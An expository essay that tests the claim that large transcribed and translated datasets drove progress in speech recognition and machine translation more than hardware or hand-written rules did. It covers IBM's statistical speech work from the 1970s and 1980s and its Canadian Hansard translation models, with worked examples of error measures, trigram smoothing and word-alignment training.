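# Data, hardware and hand-written rules in the progress of speech recognition and machine translation

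## The claim and what would test it

In speech recognition, a computer converts spoken language into written words. In machine translation, it converts text in one language into text in another. Engineers have worked on both since about 1950. The early results were narrow. A Bell Labs machine of 1952 could tell apart the ten digits, spoken by one person, with 97 to 99% accuracy. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports that by 2023 or 2024 good systems got about 1.4% of the words wrong in clearly read English audiobooks, and that Google Translate alone handles hundreds of billions of words a day in more than 100 languages.

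Over those seventy years computers became faster, researchers found better methods, and the amount of recorded speech and digital text grew enormously. It is hard to say how much each contributed to progress, because they happened together. The answer matters for forecasts of AI, since progress that depends on data may stall where nobody has the data.

In their 2012 chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discuss when machines might surpass human intelligence and what could follow. Among the forces that could speed up AI, they list hardware, algorithms and massive datasets separately. They claim that speech recognition and translation made their greatest leaps when developers gained access to huge quantities of words that people had transcribed or translated, and that faster hardware and cleverer hand-written algorithms mattered less. To argue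 that datasets would keep growing, they cite Kryder's law, the observation that the storage density of magnetic disks doubles at regular intervals. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* objected that bigger disks let people keep larger datasets, but somebody still has to produce them.

### What the systems take in and what they learn from

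A speech recognizer turns a sound wave into a string of words. It first cuts the wave into short overlapping stretches, typically starting a new one every hundredth of a second, and converts each stretch into a list of numbers that records how much energy the sound has at different pitches. A translation system turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another, usually without regard to the sentences around it.

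There are two ways to get from input to output. In the older way, experts write the knowledge down as hand-written rules: dictionaries, grammars, and transfer rules that turn the structure of one language into that of another. The English sentence "He wrote a letter to a friend" comes out in Japanese in roughly the order "friend to letter wrote", and a linguist can write a rule that moves the verb to the end. In the newer way, programmers leave a large set of numbers in the program open, and the computer sets them from examples. This is training. For translation, the computer adjusts the numbers so as to make the human translator's sentence as probable as possible given the source sentence, that is, to maximize

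P(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₙ)

where the x's are the words of the source sentence and the y's the words of the human translation. Training a recognizer works in much the same way, with stretches of sound in place of the x's.

Examples of this kind are called paired data because each contains an input and the desired output, such as a recording with its transcript or a sentence with its translation. Paired data for translation is also called parallel text. Jurafsky and Martin describe several large collections. The proceedings of the European Parliament contain between 400,000 and 2 million sentences in each of 21 languages, United Nations documents provide about 10 million sentences in six languages, and one collection from the web has 223 million sentence pairs. Translators merge and split sentences, so a program must match sentences to their translations by scoring which are likely to match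 and then finding the best overall matching.

Plain text is text in one language with no recording or translation attached. It shows which sequences of words people use, but gives no direct evidence of how a word sounds or what its Japanese equivalent is. A computer can use plain text to build a language model, which gives the probability of a sequence of words. If the sound fits both "tomorrow" and "to morrow", the language model gives the first a higher probability. For decades, most statistical systems combined a component trained on paired data with a language model trained on plain text. When "more data" improved a system, the added data may therefore have been of either kind, but the 2012 claim mentions only paired data.

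The phrase "hand-written algorithms" is also ambiguous. It may mean only hand-written rules, in which case the claim is that learning from data beat writing rules. But people also write the algorithms by which computers learn from examples. If the phrase includes those, the claim is the much stronger one that data beat every improvement in method, including better learning algorithms.

### The article behind the claim

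Muehlhauser and Salamon cite *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), a short article by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira. Google had by then built a statistical translation system using text from the web, and the three wrote confidently, having seen such a system work.

Speech recognition and translation were the biggest successes of machine learning on language, although they are harder than a task such as sorting documents by topic, which extracts only a few bits of information from each document. Halevy and colleagues attribute this success to the fact that people already transcribe and translate every day for real needs. The European Union and news agencies translate, and broadcasters caption their programmes. This work leaves a large stock of examples "in the wild" of exactly the behaviour that engineers want to automate. Such examples are called found data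 because people produced them for their own purposes and researchers later used them for training. Nobody parses sentences or tags words as nouns and verbs in the ordinary course of business, so a researcher who wants examples of parsing must pay skilled annotators, who are slow and expensive and often disagree with one another.

This is a good explanation of why two fields progressed faster than others, but it compares different tasks at one moment rather than following a single task as its data grew. Tasks that people perform daily for real needs also attract money and engineers, so translation differs from parsing in more than its supply of examples.

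Much of the remaining evidence in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" concerns plain text. The paper compares the Brown Corpus, a collection of one million English words, with the counts of word sequences that Google released in 2006, which came from a trillion words of web pages. The web text is full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but the paper argues that having a million times more of it outweighs those defects. It uses such counts for n-gram models, which are language models built from sequences of n consecutive words, and reports that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" with less data. Because that comparison changes both the model and the amount of data, it doesn't show how the elaborate model would have done with the larger collection.

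The paper returns to paired data in a passage on translation. Early systems relied on elaborate rules, while those of 2009 were mostly large tables of memorized phrases with their candidate translations, and developers added general rules only where they helped, as with dates and numbers. The paper gives no error figures for the change. It closes by advising readers to prefer unlabelled data because there is so much more of it. The abstract, which KDnuggets reprinted in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), also mentions "unlabeled, noisy data" and credits "new algorithms" with building good models from it. Muehlhauser and Salamon emphasize transcribed and translated words, which fits the paper's argument about found data better than its advice to prefer unlabelled data.

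The article offers no test of hardware's role. It comes closest when it notes that the time needed to estimate a word-counting model grows only in proportion to the data, and that many machines can often share the job. This is a reason to think that data and hardware worked together, since counting a trillion words required access to enough machines.

The article's only explicit comparison of the same algorithm with different amounts of data comes from photography. James Hays and Alexei Efros wrote a program that removes an unwanted object from a picture and fills the hole with pieces of other pictures. The program did poorly when it had thousands of photographs to draw on, but quite well when it had millions. A 2009 blog post, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Google*, called the article an "expert opinion piece", which seems fair.

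Readers argued about the photographs in the comments on The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). One objected that there may be millions of pictures of the Eiffel Tower but only a couple of most places, so a method that depends on data alone will fail nearly everywhere. Norvig answered that the program doesn't need pictures of a particular street, because it generalizes from other streets. He also made a more modest general claim than the one in the article. Where hundreds of millions of people already generate some kind of data, he said, using it despite the noise is probably a better strategy than asking a few researchers to make perfect data. The objection still has some force for language. Most languages have no large parallel texts, and the error rates that Jurafsky and Martin collect from around 2023 and 2024 include about 50% for Bengali and 51% for Swahili.

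### Measuring the errors

Tests of the claim need a measure of error. For speech it is the word error rate, which compares the recognizer's output with a correct transcript:

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the correct transcript

The error count is the smallest number of word changes that turns one string into the other. Suppose a speaker says "the minister will answer the question in the house tomorrow", which is ten words, and the recognizer outputs "the minister will answer question in the house to morrow". It has dropped one "the" (a deletion), put "to" for "tomorrow" (a substitution) and added "morrow" (an insertion). Three errors in ten words make a word error rate of 30%. Two of the three come from a stray space that a reader would hardly notice, so evaluators usually standardize spellings and contractions before they count. The rate can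 exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

The error rate depends as much on the difficulty of the speech as on the quality of the recognizer. In the same collection of results, it is 5.8% for telephone conversations between strangers and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. A fall in the error rate over the years is therefore evidence of better recognizers only if the tests were the same or equally difficult.

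Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many correct translations. The usual measure for most of the period since 2002 has been BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in *Bleu*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002). They modelled it on the word error rate but allowed for differences in wording and order, as the same group explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002). A program counts how many of the system's single words, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences also occur in a human translation. In the notation of *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) the score is

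BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. BP is a brevity penalty: it equals 1 for an output at least as long as the human translation and shrinks for anything shorter.

If the minister's sentence is now the human translation of a French original, the system might produce "tomorrow the minister will answer the question in the house". All ten words match, and so do eight of the nine two-word sequences, all but "tomorrow the". The fractions for three-word and four-word sequences are 7/8 and 6/7. The product of the four fractions is 2/3, and its fourth root is 0.90. The two sentences are the same length, so there is no length penalty and BLEU is 0.90, or 90 on the scale of 100 that many researchers use. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score.

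Two rules make the score harder to game. A word can match only as many times as it appears in the human translation, which contains "the" three times, so an output of "the" repeated ten times gets only three matches. The output "the minister will answer" matches perfectly but is too short, so the brevity penalty cuts its score to 0.22. Neither rule accounts for meaning. Replacing "tomorrow" with "yesterday" at the end of the original sentence still gives a score of 0.88, almost as high as the correct translation with the words in another order.

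Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU scores and the ratings of English-speaking judges on translations of 50 Chinese sentences, but they compared only five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people. Jurafsky and Martin warn that measures like BLEU are poor at comparing very different kinds of system and work best for judging changes to a single system. BLEU is therefore less reliable for comparing a rule-based system with a statistical one than for comparing a statistical system before and after its makers gave it more text.

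### Comparisons that bear on the claim

In a fixed-method comparison, researchers train one method on different amounts of data. The claim gains support if a recognizer's error falls steeply when its training data grows from 100 hours of transcribed speech to 1,000, and if error historically fell by a similar amount over a similar growth in data. In a fixed-data comparison, researchers train an old method and a new one on the same examples, so any difference in results comes from the method and the computing it uses. A large difference counts against the broad reading of the claim.

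Fixed-data comparisons are fairly common in these fields, partly because Charles Wayne, at the American defence research agency DARPA, encouraged them from the 1980s. Oxford Martin School's *Language* describes his approach as the "common task", in which researchers agreed on a measure, shared their training data and let neutral outsiders test the results. Without such tests, it is easy to end up with only a list of causes. Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning Takes on Translation*, for instance, is probably right to credit better hardware, massive data and improved algorithms, but it does not estimate how much each contributed.

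The contribution of hardware is hard to separate out because more data requires more calculation, and newer methods often do too. One test is whether engineers could have used the new data on the older machines. If they could have trained on it in a few weeks, they lacked data rather than hardware. If training would have taken decades, the data was useless to them until the hardware arrived, and it makes little sense to divide the credit between the two.

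In an image recognition experiment at Google, the value of extra data depended on the size of the model, and so on the computing power available to run it. *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Gupta, 2017) describes the experiment, which used 300 million labelled images, about 300 times as many as the standard collection. On a test of finding objects in pictures, the extra data brought a gain of 3% with a large neural network but only 1.87% with a smaller one.

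The relation between the amount of training data and a system's score or error is its learning curve, and two shapes matter here. In one, each doubling of the data adds the same number of points:

score = a + b × log₂(data)

Gupta reports a logarithmic relation of this kind for images. In the other, each doubling cuts the remaining error by the same percentage:

error = c × data^(−k)

If k is about 0.15, each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by about 10%. Suppose a recognizer's word error rate falls from 30% to 27% when the data is doubled. On the first shape, it loses three points at every doubling and reaches zero after ten. No real system will do that, so a curve of that shape has to bend somewhere. On the second shape, the error rate is 10.5% after ten doublings, with 1,024 times the original data. A single doubling is not enough to distinguish the two shapes, and neither are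 the two sizes of photograph collection in the 2009 article. That article suggests there may be a third shape, with a threshold beyond which there is enough data.

A learning curve also shows how much extra data would match an improvement in method. Suppose the 10% curve holds and a new method, trained on the same recordings as the old one, cuts the error by 19%. Doubling the data twice would have cut it by the same amount (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), so the new method is equivalent to having four times the data. This equivalence holds only for that system and range of data, since a different method may have a steeper curve, as the larger network did with Google's images.

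## IBM speech recognition, 1972 to 1984

In 1969 J. R. Pierce, an executive director at Bell Laboratories, called for a halt to all research on speech recognition. According to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), he thought that computers could not recognize speech until they knew a language as well as a native speaker does. Two large projects still began within three years. In one, ARPA (now DARPA) paid several universities and companies to give computers some of that knowledge. In the other, a group at IBM tried to recognize speech using much less of it.

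### ARPA's Speech Understanding project

ARPA's speech understanding project ran from 1971 to 1976. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) quotes its numerical targets. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a single narrow task. It had to get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time and use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. The word "understanding" referred to the method. *A Framework For Speech Understanding* (Paxton, 1977) explains that these systems relied heavily on grammar, meaning and context. A person asking a computer for documents is likely to say only a limited range of things, and a program can use those limits to discard most mishearings.

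Frederick Jelinek, who led the IBM group, wrote in his prize lecture *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that most of the rival ARPA teams used templates and hand-written rules. A template is a stored example of a word or sound. The program stretches and squeezes the timing of a new utterance to fit each template as well as it can, then picks the closest. This works well for a few dozen words spoken with pauses, since a user can record each of them once or twice, but badly for connected speech, in which words run together and change one another's sounds.

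James Baker's Dragon system, built at Carnegie Mellon University, instead used a hidden Markov model, a network of states with a probability for each step from one state to the next. Jelinek considered it clearly the best of the ARPA recognizers. But Harpy, from the same university, became famous for meeting the targets. Its semantic error rate was 5% with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, though only for five speakers and a narrow range of sentences.

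Jelinek counted Harpy among the rule-based systems, but Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes a more mixed design. Lowerre compared the design of Dragon with that of Hearsay-1, an earlier system that held its knowledge as procedures. He kept a network of states like Dragon's, dropped the transition probabilities, and had the program follow only a few of the most promising paths. The 1976 result is therefore weak evidence for or against statistical methods, since Harpy owed a good deal to an efficient search and to a task that allowed few sentences.

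### The noisy channel

IBM's motive was commercial. Jelinek recalled that the company feared computers would soon be fast enough for everybody and customers would stop buying better ones. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would need a lot of computing power. A task force studied the idea in 1971, and the Continuous Speech Recognition group started work in early 1972.

Only four of its first members knew anything about speech. Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written theses in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over imperfect lines, and they treated speech as such a message. The speaker has a string of words W in mind. The voice and the microphone turn it into a string of sound symbols A, and the recognizer has to work out which W the speaker sent. The best guess is the W with the highest probability given A. By Bayes' rule,

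P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the recognizer can ignore it and look for the W that maximizes

P(A|W) × P(W)

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that these words would produce these sounds. The second, P(W), comes from the language model and determines the choice between sentences that sound alike. Jelinek gave the example of "We make all our children" and "We may call our children" in a 1981 talk to business managers, printed that year in the Butler Cox Foundation's *Eighth Management Conference*.

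To build the acoustic model, the group replaced each hundredth of a second of speech with the nearest of 200 standard sound patterns, so one second became a string of 100 symbols. A hidden Markov model gives the probability of such a string. It consists of states joined by arrows. Each arrow has a probability of being followed, and following it produces one of the 200 symbols, each with its own probability. The states are "hidden" because the recognizer receives only the symbols. If a state loops back to itself with a probability of 0.8, the model stays there for five symbols on average, or a twentieth of a second, but it can stay for a longer or shorter time, so the same model can match both slow and fast speech.

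Small models of single sounds, joined end to end, make a model of a word. Jelinek's example was the word "two", modelled as a "t" with or without a puff of air, followed by a short or long "oo". Word models joined in the same way make a model of a sentence, and P(A|W) is the total probability of all the paths through the sentence model that produce A.

The probabilities still had to be estimated. Jelinek told the managers that nobody was going to hire a million phoneticians to listen to the radio and count pronunciations. The group instead used an algorithm that mathematicians had published by 1972. It starts with rough probabilities and works out how likely each path is for each training recording. It then estimates how often the speaker used each arrow, uses those counts to update the probabilities, and repeats. The algorithm needs recordings and their transcripts, but nobody has to mark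 where one sound ends and the next begins. Transcribed speech would have been far less useful without this algorithm, so it is hard to credit the data alone for the group's progress.

The group began with an artificial task in which people read computer-generated sentences aloud in a soundproof room. The sentences, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol", came from a grammar with a 250-word vocabulary. The grammar allowed 14 million sentences, but at most about 24 words could come next at any point. On 100 test sentences, the recognizer got 96.4% of the words right in November 1974, 99.4% in August 1977 and all of them in August 1978. Because the group had the grammar, it knew the probability of each word sequence, P(W), exactly and needed no text to estimate it. The improvement must therefore have come from better acoustic models, a better search or more recordings,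 but Jelinek did not say how much each contributed.

IBM measured the difficulty of such tasks by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the recognizer must choose from at each step. Jelinek put it at 7 for IBM's grammar and 2 for ARPA's. The ARPA figure may not apply to Harpy, because Jelinek's examples of ARPA sentences are questions about warships, and Harpy's task was retrieving documents.

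### Trigrams

Real English has no finite list of permitted sentences, so the group had to estimate P(W). At the suggestion of John Cocke, an IBM computer designer, it used n-grams of three words, called trigrams, and predicted each word from the two before it:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) ≈ P(w₁, w₂) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × P(w₄ | w₂, w₃) × … × P(wₖ | wₖ₋₂, wₖ₋₁)

In a later abstract, Jelinek described this as sorting histories into classes, with all sentence beginnings that end in the same two words in one class. The obvious way to estimate each factor is to divide the number of times the three words occur together in some large text by the number of times the first two do.

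The trouble is that most trigrams never occur. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion of them, and a text of 1.5 million words can contain at most 0.15% of that number. An unseen trigram gets a probability of zero, which makes the whole product zero, and the recognizer then can't output the sentence however clearly the speaker says it. The group's remedy was to mix the trigram fraction with the fractions for word pairs and single words:

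P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The f's are the fractions counted in the text, and the weights λ add up to 1. This is smoothing by linear interpolation.

Suppose that in 1.5 million words of text "the laser" occurs 200 times. "Beam" follows it 60 times and "pulse" never does. "Laser" occurs 1,000 times in all, followed by "beam" 250 times and by "pulse" 30 times. "Beam" makes up 0.4% of all words and "pulse" 0.1%. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimates are

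P(beam | the laser) = 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.2554

P(pulse | the laser) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0091

"Beam" is still 28 times as probable as "pulse", but the recognizer can now choose "pulse" if the acoustic evidence for it is good enough. The weights have to be estimated on text left out of the counts, because the trigram fraction always fits the counted text best and would get all the weight.

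Trigrams could also cause errors. In one test sentence, the recognizer mistook "if" for "be", which gave "may be desired be". Because "may be desired to be" is much more common, the recognizer inserted a "to" that the speaker had never said.

### The search for text

The group now needed English text that a computer could read, and there was little of it in the 1970s. Brown and Mercer (2013) describe the search in *Oh, yes, everything's right on schedule, Fred*. Robert Mercer and his colleagues first tried IBM's own manuals, then looked at Voice of America broadcasts, which were supposed to use only 850 words. Next they paid typists to copy out children's books such as the Hardy Boys and Tom Sawyer, and soon had about a million words. They gave up each of these sources because its vocabulary was too large for the recognizer, so more text was available at this stage than they could use.

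Fred Damerau, a linguist at the laboratory, then told them that the US patent office had put its laser patents on computer. Patent lawyers write repetitively, which was what the group wanted. It selected the sentences that used only the 1,000 most frequent words. Mercer recalled that these came to about 1.5 million words. In a 1981 talk, Jelinek put the entire patent collection at about 2 million words and the selection at only 72,000, so the size of the training text is uncertain.

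The group needed more text as the vocabulary grew. It obtained a couple of million words of letters by the physicist Richard Garwin, 20 million words of Associated Press news and 60 million from a publisher of Braille books. An oil company would provide only a sorted list of the 11-word sequences in its documents, and the group reconstructed the documents from the overlaps. The largest collection came from the government's antitrust suit against IBM, for which the company had hired hundreds of keypunch operators to type up the depositions. It held about 100 million words by the time the group heard of it. Cocke tested a collection's breadth by asking whether it contained words such as "hacksaw" and "pickle", and only the depositions passed. He later told the group about the Canadian parliamentary record, and the group also used its English half for the language model.

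Mercer's saying "there's no data like more data" refers to this search for text. He used it in 2013 to introduce the list of collections, all of them plain text except the Canadian record, which also had a French version. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, dates the remark to a meeting at Arden House in 1985. Historians tend to date the change of outlook earlier. A project description from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science presents the saying as the group's mandate beginning in 1972, and Green (2026), reviewing a book by Xiaochang Li, reports that Li traces today's "data orthodoxy" to speech processing. 1972 seems too early a date for IBM wanting large amounts of text, because the group's first task needed none and the group then turned down a million words of children's books.

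### How much speech, and what more of it was worth

The group used very little transcribed speech. For the patent sentences, one man read aloud for about two hours, perhaps 20,000 words. The group made this paired data for the purpose and didn't have to transcribe it, since the speaker was reading from a text. The recognizer got about 92% of the words right. Its word error rate could have been higher than 8%, because that measure also counts wrongly inserted words.

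Some of IBM's best work reduced the amount of speech a recognizer needed from each new user. If every word has its own acoustic model, the user must record every word several times, which is impractical for a large vocabulary. Models assembled from shared sounds avoid this. *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1988) reports that by then the group's recognizer had a vocabulary of 20,000 words and required only about 20 minutes of speech from a new user. The paper also compares sound units defined by phonetics experts with units a computer derived from recordings. Over eight speakers, the word error rate was 3.5% with the experts' units and 2.5% with the computer's. This is good evidence against relying on hand-written knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the effect of more data, although the computer's units did need extra recordings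 of every word in the vocabulary, which IBM got from temporary office workers.

There seems to be no learning curve for IBM's recognizer from these years. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, complained that figures relating error to the amount of training speech were hard to find. The figures he did find come from experiments that Lamel and colleagues published in 2000 and 2002, on recognizers that descended from designs like IBM's. The word error rate was 33.3% with one hour of transcribed speech, 20.7% with 33 hours, and 18.0% with 123 hours. Each doubling of the training speech gave a relative reduction in error of about 9% between one and 33 hours, and about 7% between 33 and 123 hours.

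Lamel and colleagues also varied the amount of plain text used to train the language model, while training the recognizer on recordings it had transcribed itself. With four hours of speech and 1.8 million words of text, the error rate was 54.1%. Increasing the text to more than a billion words lowered the error rate to 37.3%. With the smaller amount of text, they needed 135 hours of speech to do as well. At least 550 times as much text therefore had the same effect as about 34 times as much speech. The comparison probably overstates the value of text, since a better language model also improves the transcripts used to train the recognizer. Even so, it suggests that Mercer was right to look for plain text, which the 2012 claim leaves out.

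### Computing power and Tangora

The patent recognizer was far too slow to use, taking 70 minutes of computing on an IBM 370/168 mainframe to recognize one minute of speech. Jelinek joked that a speaker could not learn to talk more clearly to the machine when the output arrived five months later. He thought the work would go much faster on hardware that did many calculations in parallel.

In about 1978 the group began work on Tangora, a dictation system named after a champion typist. It was to recognize sentences from IBM's internal correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and the group promised management that it would run in essentially real time by 1984. The group kept the promise with a set of array processors, machines that carry out the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Part of the gain in speed came from making the problem easier, since Tangora's users paused between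 words and the program no longer had to work out where each one began.

More text would not have removed this bottleneck. The mainframe of 1981 could count trigrams in a larger collection, but it could not have recognized dictation in a useful time. With faster machines, the program would still have needed text to learn which words follow which. IBM needed the text, the processors and a method that could use both to make a working product.

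### The remark about linguists

Jelinek is best known for saying that his recognizer improved whenever he fired a linguist, but the wording and date are uncertain. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, places the remark at a 1985 workshop and gives it as "Every time we fire a phonetician/linguist, the performance of our system goes up". Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* cites Jurafsky and Martin's textbook for Jelinek's own, milder recollection, "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". Cox (2010), in the linguistics mailing list post *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, noted that Jelinek seemed to trace the remark to a talk he gave in 1988. Both dates are later than the work described here.

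Jelinek's lecture says that IBM management lent the group three linguists at the start and that they later returned to their old department. It mentions no firings. One of the linguists, Stanley Petrick, had offered to "just make a little grammar" for the language model but never did, and the group turned to trigrams. Jelinek wrote that he and his colleagues were unhappy with such a crude model and "sure" that a grammatical one would be better. In 1987 they commissioned the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of a large number of English sentences, so that a computer could learn grammar from examples. They asked for quantity even if quality suffered somewhat, and preferred intelligent native speakers to experts as annotators. They also tried adding the parts of speech of the preceding words to the language model, but this did not help.

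## IBM translation from Canadian parliamentary records, 1987 to 1994

J. R. Pierce, who called for a halt to speech recognition research in 1969, had earlier chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US government set up in 1964 to judge machine translation. In its 1966 report, the committee concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, cost about twice as much, and had no foreseeable prospect of becoming useful. It recommended spending on linguistics and on aids for human translators instead. The report helped to end most American work on machine translation, and funding nearly disappeared for over a decade.

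### Translation by rules

The systems that survived ran on hand-written rules. The best known was SYSTRAN, which the US Air Force used for Russian from 1970 and the European Commission for English and French from 1976. Such systems analyse the source sentence, transfer the analysis to the other language and build a sentence from it.

To translate the French sentence "Le ministre ne répondra pas à la question", a rule-based program looks up each word and finds that "répondra" is a future form of the verb "répondre". Grammar rules identify "le ministre" as the subject and treat "ne" and "pas" as a single negation. The dictionary gives "answer" for "répondre", and a transfer rule drops the "à" because "answer" needs no preposition here. Rules for English then put "will not" before the verb to produce "The minister will not answer the question".

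Somebody had to foresee each of these steps. If nobody had written the rule about "à", the program kept producing "answer to the question" until a linguist noticed. Such systems therefore improved slowly, as their makers added words and exceptions over many years.

### How IBM came to the Hansard

Canadian law requires parliament to keep its proceedings, the Hansard, in both English and French. Members speak in either language, and translators produce the other version. The translations are a clear example of found data, because Canada paid for them for its own reasons.

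According to Brown and Mercer, John Cocke heard about the computer files of the Canadian parliamentary records from a stranger sitting next to him on a plane. At first the IBM speech group used only the English half, because Jelinek kept everybody busy with speech. In 1987 or 1988, while Jelinek was on summer holiday at Cape Cod, they tried the French half. When he came back, he surprised them by telling them to write it up.

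Jelinek recalled that he and Mercer picked translation as a new problem on their after-lunch walks, chose French because it was close to English, and only then looked for parallel text, which they were lucky to find. But when someone asked in 2013 why the group had moved from speech to translation, Mercer answered, "Probably because of the Hansards data." Brown added that they would have worked on Japanese if the data had been Japanese, with much less success. On either account, there would have been no project without the parallel text, which is good evidence for the claim. Brown's remark also shows that the first success owed something to an easy pair of languages.

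The Canadian files were also unusually convenient. Mercer said they were "pretty clean". Dekai Wu, who set out in 1992 to repeat the IBM work on the records of Hong Kong's legislature, told Brown and Mercer that those records were on obsolete tapes, in the format of a defunct word processor, with in-house character codes. It took him five months to find a machine that could read the tapes.

### Matching the sentences

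*Aligning Sentences in Parallel Corpora* (Brown, Lai and Mercer, 1991) describes how IBM turned the parliamentary files into sentence pairs. The files covered 1973 to 1986 and contained about 3.5 million English sentences and 3.7 million French ones. Missing or mislabelled files put the two versions out of step by as many as 90,000 sentences in places. The program first lined up landmarks such as session numbers, times and speakers' names, and discarded the text where these disagreed, about a tenth of the total.

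Between landmarks it ignored the words and looked only at how many of them each sentence contained. Long sentences usually have long translations. The group assumed that the logarithm of the ratio

French length / English length

follows a bell curve, and estimated its mean as 0.072 and its variance as 0.043. On those figures about two thirds of French sentences are between 0.87 and 1.32 times as long as their English partners. Suppose English sentences of 12 and 25 words stand opposite a single French sentence of 40 words. The program can pair 25 with 40 and leave the 12 unmatched, or it can take both English sentences together, 37 words against 40. The second is far more probable. Dynamic programming, a way of finding the best overall solution without trying every combination, chose the most probable matching for each stretch of text.

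The job ran for ten days on a mainframe and produced 2,869,041 pairs of single sentences. The group checked 1,000 pairs by hand and found six in which the sentences were not translations of each other.

### Learning which words correspond

The sentence pairs don't show which French word goes with which English one. To work this out, the group used expectation-maximization, the algorithm that had trained its speech recognizer. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), by Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, describes five models of increasing complexity. The first, Model 1, ignores word order. Its main quantities are the probabilities t(f|e) that an English word e produces a French word f.

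Each round of training has two steps. In the first, every French word in a sentence pair divides one vote among the English words of that pair, in proportion to the current probabilities:

share of f that goes to e = t(f|e) / (t(f|e₁) + … + t(f|eₗ))

where e₁ to eₗ are the words of the English sentence. In the second step, the program adds up the shares over all sentence pairs and recalculates the probabilities:

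new t(f|e) = shares of f that went to e / all shares that went to e

Suppose the whole collection is two pairs, "la chambre" with "the house" and "la réponse" with "the answer". (This example leaves out the real model's "empty" English word, which is for French words with no English source.) There are three French words, so every probability starts at 1/3.

In the first pair, "la" and "chambre" each add 1/2 to the counts for "the" and "house". In the second, "la" and "réponse" each add 1/2 to the counts for "the" and "answer". The count for "the" is now 2, with 1 from "la", 1/2 from "chambre" and 1/2 from "réponse". Dividing each contribution by that total gives the probabilities for "the" at the end of this first round, which are 1/2 for "la", 1/4 for "chambre" and 1/4 for "réponse". "House" has 1/2 from "la" and 1/2 from "chambre", so each has a probability of 1/2.

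The program has learned only that "la" appears with "the" more often than the other words do. In the second round, this helps it match "house" with "chambre". The probability of "chambre" is now 1/4 given "the" and 1/2 given "house", so the program assigns two thirds of the count for "chambre" to "house".

| Probability | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" produces "la" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
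| "the" produces "chambre" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "house" produces "chambre" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| "house" produces "la" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

With more rounds, "the" moves towards "la" and "house" towards "chambre", although nobody has given the program a dictionary.

Model 2 takes account of word positions, which Model 1 ignores. Model 3 adds the number of French words that each English word produces. For example, "not" usually produces two, "ne … pas". Models 4 and 5 let groups of words move together. The group trained the models in sequence, starting each from the results of the one before, because only Model 1 is sure to reach the same best answer from any reasonable starting point.

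IBM's results reflected its use of parliamentary records. In a 1990 experiment, the most probable French translation of "hear" was "bravo", because members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" in English and "Bravo!" in French.

### The 1988 review and the papers of 1990 and 1993

The group sent its first results to COLING, a conference on computational linguistics. A reviewer replied on 1 March 1988 that by 1950 researchers had recognized that the statistical approach was mistaken, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". Jelinek called the review a rejection, but Brown recalled that the conference accepted the paper, and *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) appears in the proceedings.

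The reviewer was thinking of Warren Weaver, an American mathematician who had proposed statistical translation in 1949. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), who made the Hansard famous, blamed the failure of Weaver's idea as much on weak computers as on the shortage of text that a computer could read. They noted that computers had become about 100,000 times faster since 1950.

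By 1990 the group had about three million sentence pairs, but their test of the word model used 40,000 of them, just over 1%, and only the 9,000 most common words in each language. The vocabulary was small partly because they did not yet know how to add up all the ways of linking two sentences word by word. Two sentences of 20 words can be linked in 21²⁰ ways, or about 3 × 10²⁶. The calculation with shares above avoids this problem by handling each French word separately, so the work grows with the sum of the two sentence lengths. Brown and colleagues had found this shortcut by 1993, and trained on 1,778,620 pairs with 42,005 English and 58,016 French words.

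They also realized that their 1988 method was equivalent to a single round of Model 1. After one round on "The door is red", the model still treats "red" as a possible translation of "porte", the French for door. Further rounds on the same sentences remove this error. This counts against the broad reading of the claim, that data mattered more than any improvement in method. The group already had the parallel text, but most of it was of little use until the learning algorithm improved.

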